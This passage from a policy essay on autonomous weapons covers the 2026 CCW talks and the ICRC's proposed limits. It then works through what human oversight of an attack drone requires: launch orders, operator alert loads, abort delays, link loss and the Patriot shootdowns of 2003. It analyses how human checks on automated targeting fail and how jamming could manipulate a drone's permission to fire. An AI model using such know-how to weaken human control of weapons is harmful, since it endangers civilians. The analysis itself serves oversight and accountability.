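| Duration | Only while aircraft need the radar out of action | Until the traffic or the launchers' likely position changes | Only while the report on who is inside remains reliable |

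The limits would probably permit a radar-seeking drone in some places, and a launcher-seeking drone in fewer. For a command post in an ordinary house, the permitted area could contain only one building, which people had already checked, so a person would have chosen the target and the drone would only have to fly there.

The limits also differ in how much they achieve. In the earlier example of a valley with 5 launchers and 2,000 other vehicles, the sensitive software reported 4.5 launchers and 20 other vehicles on average. If the commander allows only five attacks and the drones attack the reported vehicles in random order, they will hit about one launcher and four other vehicles. The cap prevents about 16 wrong attacks, but about four out of five attacks are still wrong.

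Now suppose reliable intelligence places all five launchers in a part of the valley with only 200 other vehicles, and the commander confines the search to that part. On average, the software will correctly identify 4.5 launchers and mistake 2 other vehicles for launchers, so about 70 per cent of the attacks will be on launchers. If the intelligence is wrong and the launchers are elsewhere, there will be only about two attacks, both on the wrong vehicles.

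A cap on attacks also has to specify whether it applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. A limit of one attack per drone would change nothing for a swarm of 50 munitions that explode on their targets, because each can attack only once anyway. The definition's reference to components operating together might allow lawyers to treat the swarm as one system and apply the cap to it as a whole, but the draft does not settle this.

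### Two limits the Red Cross wants

The ICRC supports the two-level approach but considers the draft too weak. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC says that earlier drafts contained this restriction, apparently referring to the words "military objects", and that the draft report of July 2026 omitted it.

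The ICRC's reason is that a tank remains a military object, while an object that is military only because of how it is used may become civilian again before the weapon strikes. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to its ordinary route. If an autonomous drone had a target profile of that bus, the bus would still match it the next day, when it might be carrying schoolchildren.

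This restriction would rule out a search for command posts in houses. It would also rule out a drone that looks for propane tanks at petrol stations, if the drone counts as autonomous. Armed forces could no longer use these weapons against some lawful targets, including lorries carrying ammunition. But they could still attack those lorries if a person chose them, so the military disadvantage seems moderate where communications work. It would be greater where jamming is heavy.

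The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by a person's presence, so it might also cover software that recognises a command post partly by the people coming and going. The ban would still allow a weapon that searches for launchers, even though launchers have crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

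### What disappeared in September

The July draft still contained fairly detailed rules on human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's paragraph 36, which would allow only a person to change a weapon's targets and mission and would require states to be able to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC wanted to keep a separate requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, and that people be able to trace and explain how the weapons work.

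On the last day of the talks, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the deletions also covered ethical considerations and predictable and reliable operation. It describes a closed meeting without UN cameras or civil society observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

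The two agencies relay the same newspaper report, so they count as one source. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Public statements support part of the report. Austria complained a week later that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control.

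The effect of deleting the review of AI-selected targets depends on the clause's scope, which is uncertain because Xinhua paraphrases the clause without quoting it. If the clause required a person to check every target before every strike, it would have ended the use of weapons that choose targets after launch. But it may have applied only to target lists that software prepares for officers.

The experts' report is not binding, and delegates differ in how they describe what remains in it. The American delegate praised its paragraphs on control and human judgement, and Italy said the report contained measures to put these ideas into practice. The limits in the December draft show what many states were prepared to discuss, but they do not amount to an agreement.

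### Why states disagree about a treaty

Russia maintains that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new preventive bans or restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" that could reduce the harm of war. Its statement included no evidence for this. Russia accepts the need for human control, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, Russia would decide whether the crew that sent a drone into Zaporizhzhia had exercised enough control.

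Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In September its delegate proposed a mandate of several years in which experts would clarify how existing rules apply and governments would voluntarily share their practices. Smaller groups would work on legal and technical questions. There is some sense in this, because the technology is changing quickly and a rule written for today's drones may fit the next ones badly. But the experts had met formally for only 30 days in three years. If they lacked time, longer meetings would help, and those meetings could just as well be treaty negotiations.

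Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria wants legal clarity and fears that countries will interpret the law differently. It also argues that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions left open in September. Switzerland wants binding rules too, but would accept an agreement that combined them with political commitments.

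Existing law already forbids a drone attack on a house full of civilians. The best argument for a new treaty is that specific limits are easier to check. To show that a strike on a house was disproportionate, investigators have to establish what the commander knew and expected. If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, investigators would have to establish only that the weapon had chosen the house by itself. That is a narrower question, though the Zaporizhzhia and Libya cases show that it can still be difficult to answer.

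Other countries shared the reluctance of the United States and Russia. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding agreement. India, which has bought Harpys, wanted the group to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China committed itself to very little by supporting "consensus-based negotiations" towards a mandate that everyone could accept.

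### The November review conference

The number of governments in favour had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the conference, but its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly too strong if Jurist is right that the total includes states merely "open to" negotiating one.

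Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted a formal proposal in October. It provided for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). It listed no prohibitions but would have built on the experts' September report.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty, and the decisive meetings took place behind closed doors, but other reports confirm the outcome. The proposed wording changed as the week went on:

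| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" |
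| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The supporters conceded both points.

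Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" was a larger concession than replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate", because an instrument can also be a political declaration that creates no legal duties. The change to "elaborate" attracted much of the attention but may matter least, since the UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention, a binding treaty, also had a mandate to "elaborate" it.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the text and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia, the United States or any other member can block the text and, later, its adoption as a protocol. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, but a government that disliked the rules might still try to stop them, since a treaty that many countries joined would put pressure on those that did not. Turkey may have had a similar concern in September,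 when it insisted that the experts' text does not reflect settled customary law, which can bind states without a treaty.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument and not the instrument itself. But after more than a decade of talks, states have not agreed that there should be any new legal rule.

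Løvold concludes that states serious about regulation must now pursue it outside the CCW. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September that moving the talks out of the CCW could deepen divisions. A treaty among willing states could set clear limits sooner, but it would probably not bind the forces that are developing these drones fastest.

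### What Washington and Beijing said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

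Even if both leaders were sincere, "involved" could cover almost any degree of human control. An officer who approves each strike is involved, and so is a crew that sets a Harpy's search area and never learns which radar it hit. The commitment would rule out a system that starts an attack without any human decision, but it doesn't specify whether a person must see the target first.

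## What human oversight would require at each stage of a mission

"Involved" has no definite meaning until someone decides what people do at each step of an attack. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes exercises that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held with 198 experts from 75 countries. The exercises divided the last phase of a mission into five steps: finding the target, tracking it, making final checks, attacking and assessing the result. At each step, the experts could choose full manual control or a human in, on or out of the loop. Of the 1,024 possible arrangements, 781 have a human in the loop for at least one step, so a promise to keep a human in the loop leaves most of the details open.

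### The order before launch

Suppose a commander learns at 6:00 in the morning that a launcher is probably in the wooded valley, near a farmhouse. The commander has a drone that can search the valley and attack by itself. An order could permit the drone to attack one model of launcher, once, in the eastern part of the valley, between 6:30 and 7:15, and forbid any attack near the farmhouse or the village.

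The commander has to judge the whole attack when the weapon is activated. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), produced by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats activation as the start of the attack. From then on, the weapon endangers everything in the area that matches its target profile.

The time limit matters partly because more vehicles keep arriving, and the software could mistake any of them for a launcher. Suppose the eastern part of the valley holds 200 harmless vehicles at 6:30 and another 100 drive in every hour. By 7:15, the software will have examined 275 of them. If it made no errors in a test with 3,000 harmless vehicles, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would have a 24 per cent chance of mistaking at least one of the 275 for a launcher.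 If the commander let it search for five hours, it would examine 700 vehicles, and the chance would rise to 50 per cent.

The true rate may be much lower, but the commander can't know that from the test. The figure holds only for the same software and similar traffic. The commander should receive this evidence with the drone and be free to refuse a drone that comes without it.

Forbidden zones protect people only if the drone knows where it is. If jamming leaves it unsure of its position by 500 metres, a 300-metre zone around the farmhouse offers little protection. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Michael Carey, Lieber Institute, 2026) addresses this problem by proposing that commanders divide the map into areas, decide how much a drone may do by itself in each one, and give each permission an expiry time. The drone carries the map and a clock, so the limits still apply when the radio link fails.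 It should not be allowed to act alone in an area if its position error is too large for that area.

### Route changes that need approval

The commander can approve a flight corridor when giving the order. Inside the corridor, the drone could turn away from a new threat without further approval, because someone has already considered who lives below. It should need approval to leave the corridor, especially if the new route crosses a town, whatever weights the route planner uses.

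Human oversight would also require checking whether a detour affects the attack. If avoiding a new missile site delays the drone by half an hour, it may reach the valley at 7:10, five minutes before its permission to attack expires. Extending the permission to eight o'clock would be a new decision to attack, even though it would look like a small change to the flight plan, and someone would have to check again who is in the farmhouse.

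If nobody answers a request for a detour in time, the drone should wait inside the corridor or turn back. Otherwise detours would go ahead whenever the operator was too busy to reject them.

Requiring the operator to approve every turn would also be a mistake, because it would use up attention the operator needs later. SIPRI suggests that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to the target area than when it is armed and searching. The UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) mentions research on reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera" and leave handling the aircraft to software.

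### What a person must see at the target

To confirm the target, a person needs a clear view of the object and the ground around it, including any nearby buildings, such as a farmhouse. The screen should also show when the drone took the picture, how old the last report on those buildings is, and any reason to doubt the identification, such as a net hiding the back half of a vehicle.

Puscas writes that operators must be able to observe what a system is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. In the valley, prediction matters most when the operator hesitates. The screen has to show whether the drone will keep circling or attack if the operator does nothing.

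A simpler screen is not always safer. Some of the experts Puscas cites think that simple displays merely hide a system's complexity from its users. But a fuller display takes longer to read. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to compare the object with pictures of launchers, 25 seconds to look for people nearby and 15 seconds to check the map and the latest reports. Checking one target would then take a minute, if everything is clear.

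SIPRI distinguishes four ways a person can take part in choosing a target: choosing it unaided, picking it from the software's list, approving the software's choice, or only having the power to veto that choice. A person who approves the software's choices without really considering them does little more than one with a veto, and SIPRI says the weapon could then effectively be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

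The operator also needs a way to abort that works in time. Suppose the drone takes 20 seconds from approval to impact. The video arrives two seconds late, the operator needs four seconds to notice a child and react, the command takes two seconds to reach the drone, and the drone takes two more to turn away. The operator then can't save anyone who comes into view in the last ten seconds. SIPRI notes that delays can range from milliseconds to minutes, and even a half-minute delay would make the abort button useless here. Before launch, the commander should also choose an empty field where the drone can go if the operator aborts.

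### How many alerts one operator can check

Suppose one operator supervises several drones. Each drone sends an average of six alerts an hour, at random times. An alert is a request to confirm a target, and each check takes the operator one minute.

| Drones | Alerts per hour | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 30 | 50% | 30 seconds |
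| 9 | 54 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 12 | 72 | 120% | Grows all the time |

With nine drones, the operator can barely keep up over an hour, and because the alerts come in bunches, some have to wait. After four and a half minutes, the launcher may have moved, or a car may have stopped beside it. With twelve drones, the operator falls behind by twelve alerts an hour and has to check each one less carefully, ignore some or let launchers escape.

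More operators would solve this at a price. SIPRI quotes a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe number of people:

People needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The payloads are the vehicles' sensors or weapons, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and twelve such drones would need 25. Armed forces are unlikely to accept that number, because they want autonomy partly to save operators. The formula may also be too strict for drones that are still on their way to the valley. But it assigns different people to watch the target, the surroundings and the machine, and one operator with twelve drones can't watch all of these at once.

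### How approvers fail: the Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft even though its crews could have stopped it. In March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the crew of an American aircraft mistook a battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The following week, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

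*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft.

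The software misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before any shot. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, probably because of radio interference, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18.

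The second look failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do, so adding a person to the process had created a new way to fire by mistake.

The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. During the war, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two errors in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005 per cent, but because real targets were rare, as in the search for launchers, those errors made up two of Patriot's eleven engagements.

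The problem was also technical. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, and batteries received little information from other radars. The board called for more operator control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A general described the crews' work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

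An operator looking for a launcher can often wait, whereas Patriot crews had very little time, so the comparison may exaggerate the time pressure on the operator. The boredom could be similar, though. According to Puscas, people become less likely to notice a failure as the automation becomes more reliable. If an operator checks 20 alerts a day and the software is wrong about one alert in a thousand, the operator will meet an error every 50 days on average, and may have got into the habit of approving alerts by then.

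In a SIPRI study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun extend the warning to software that only recommends targets. They fear that speed and automation bias will lead users to approve recommendations passively, making the software an autonomous weapon in practice. Their example is Gospel, an Israeli system that reportedly recommends targets quickly while a person formally authorises each strike. The study draws on earlier research and consultations with experts, not new experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) adds that faster recommendations leave users less time, if any, to notice biases in the software.

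Operators can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, which SIPRI's 2020 study attributes to such distrust. Puscas instead blames a confusing display and too much trust in the ship's combat system. Experts draw opposite lessons from this disaster, so a general instruction to trust the machine less will not help operators much.

Training with difficult cases is more promising. Hawley criticises the Army for teaching routine drills and wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system. An armed force could include fake launchers in exercises and count how many its operators reject. It could also ask operators to search for reasons against the attack, such as a car behind the farmhouse. Puscas and SIPRI both cite British military research which found that people stay more alert when they search for something than when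 they only monitor, so these operators may do better than those who wait to press "approve".

### When the radio link fails

The commander must decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. In an example from Persi Paoli and colleagues, the drone starts a countdown. If contact has not returned when the time runs out, the drone flies to an agreed area, circles for a while, and then goes home or comes down in a preselected place. An armed drone could also continue the attack.

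| Response | Military value | Risk to civilians | As information ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort and come down in a chosen area | The drone is lost and the launcher survives | The drone may hit people in that area | The area may no longer be empty |
| Return to base | The drone can try again, but the launcher may leave | The drone may crash on the way | The old route may cross new threats or crowds |
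| Continue the attack | The drone may destroy the launcher | Nobody can stop a wrong attack | The launcher may leave and civilians may arrive |

Suppose an operator sees the launcher standing alone, and then the link fails. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance that the launcher is still there halves every 20 minutes, and there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that civilians arrive and stay.

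| Minutes since the operator's last look | Launcher still there | Civilians nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 71% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 18% |
| 40 | 25% | 33% |
| 60 | 13% | 45% |

After about 35 minutes, a drone that attacks the same spot is as likely to hit civilians as the launcher. The 35-minute figure shows why an approval should expire, but it is not a legal threshold, and the attack could be disproportionate much earlier. A drone that looks for the launcher again before it attacks could avoid hitting an empty field, but its software might select a tanker lorry instead.

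Whether a drone should continue its mission after losing its link depends largely on when the link fails. If it fails ten seconds before impact, after a person has confirmed the target, the drone would be relying on information that is ten seconds old. Continuing then seems acceptable, at least if turning away would not be safer. If the link fails before anyone has seen a target, the software will choose one if the drone continues. It should do so only if the commander approved such a search before launch.

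The link may also return briefly. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, argues that a drone should lose permission to attack at once when its information gets worse, but regain it slowly. Otherwise an enemy could influence when the drone may fire by switching a jammer on and off. In the valley, a link that returns for one second should not revive an approval from 20 minutes earlier, and the operator should look again. The F-18 was the victim of a similar mistake, in which making the launchers ready also restored their ability to fire automatically.

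One objection is that an enemy could protect every launcher with a jammer. Oktenli replies that the drone can still be allowed to do other things, such as follow the launcher, move to a better position or pass on information later. This reduces the risk of breaking off an attack, but a launcher that escapes may still fire at a city and kill civilians.

Another Modern War Institute article uses "commander's intent" as a model for drones without a communications link. Officers explain a mission's purpose so that their soldiers can act sensibly when orders don't arrive. But a drone, like the F-16 in Have Raider II, can follow only the intentions people have given it.

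### Approval at launch or at the target

Some experts think human judgement belongs in the decision before launch. War on the Rocks recommends giving up the language of the "loop" because it implies constant oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. Carey goes further and calls the requirement for a human to approve each attack "effectively dead" after the experience of Ukraine. Such approval needs a radio link, time and an attentive operator, and all three are often missing in war. He thinks people who approve targets within seconds are only signing off on the machine's judgement.

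Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want a treaty prohibiting weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control. SIPRI concludes that earlier decisions cannot replace human control at the time someone uses the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun are concerned that a judgement made before launch can go out of date, a concern that also arose with the Harpy.

In the earlier example of the valley, the software on its strict setting reported 3 launchers and 2 harmless vehicles among 2,000. The table shows how many harmless vehicles the drones would attack on average, with and without a person checking each report.

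| Search area | Nobody checks | A person catches 20% of errors | A person catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole valley, 2,000 harmless vehicles | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| One part of it, 200 harmless vehicles | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

In this case, a good limit set before launch prevents as many wrong attacks as a careful check at the target, and using both prevents far more. A careless check prevents very few. If the person checking carefully also rejects one real launcher in ten, the number of launchers hit falls only slightly, from 3 to 2.7.

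The limit still depends on good intelligence about where the launchers are, and only a person with a working link to the drone can respond to changes after launch.

Carey is right that a decision by a commander with time to think can be worth more than an operator's hurried click. But his maps also go out of date. An area without civilians at six o'clock may have refugees in it at seven, and a drone without a link can't receive a new map. He acknowledges that keeping the maps right as the battle moves is "the real work". He also overstates his case when he writes that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. If an operator can check half of the attacks properly, people are protected in that half. Such checks do harm only if commanders relax the other limits because they count on the operator.

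Approval before launch seems sufficient only if the target is military by nature, civilians are absent and likely to stay away, the search is short, and the software has passed tests in similar surroundings. Otherwise, a person should confirm the target during the mission. If jamming prevents this, the drone should not attack, even though some launchers will escape. A commander who believes that a launcher is about to fire at a city might reasonably accept more risk, but should make that choice before launch and record it.

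### Records, damage and investigation

If the drone hits the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know what people decided and what they knew at the time. The commander's headquarters should keep the order, the map, the software version, the test results and the names of those who approved them. Carey wants every boundary on the map to show who drew it, when they drew it and when it expires. Investigators could then ask whether the commander had good reason to mark the area as empty, and whether the drone's rating was justified.

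The record should also include the operator's screen and the radio traffic, including alerts that the operator rejected. It should distinguish approving an attack from merely not stopping it, and show how long the operator looked at the screen.

A drone without a link can't send such records, and much of what it stores may be lost on impact. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make it very hard to check whether an attack was lawful. The order at headquarters may then be almost the only evidence, which is another reason to write it precisely and to send a second drone, if one is available, to film the attack.

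Someone then has to find out what the drone hit. If the software mistook a tanker lorry for a launcher, the same software may later report a burning launcher. Blanchard and Bruun list damage assessment among the possible uses of AI, so a force could easily count such an error as a success and trust the software even more. A person, or at least a different source of information, should check the result. The check should include the farmhouse, because confirming that a launcher was destroyed does not show whether the people next door were hurt.

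A second attack should need a new approval because the first explosion changes the scene, and neighbours or an ambulance may reach the wreck within minutes.

Investigators also have to decide who was at fault. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", because developers, testers, commanders and operators all influence what an autonomous weapon does. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) shows how decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels affect one another. An inquiry that begins with the operator's final action may miss the most important decisions.

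After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crew acted as the Army had trained them. Punishing the officer would also have left the automatic mode and the training unchanged. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and an investigation should examine all three. It should also cover false alarms that an operator caught in time, because they can expose the same faults before anyone dies.
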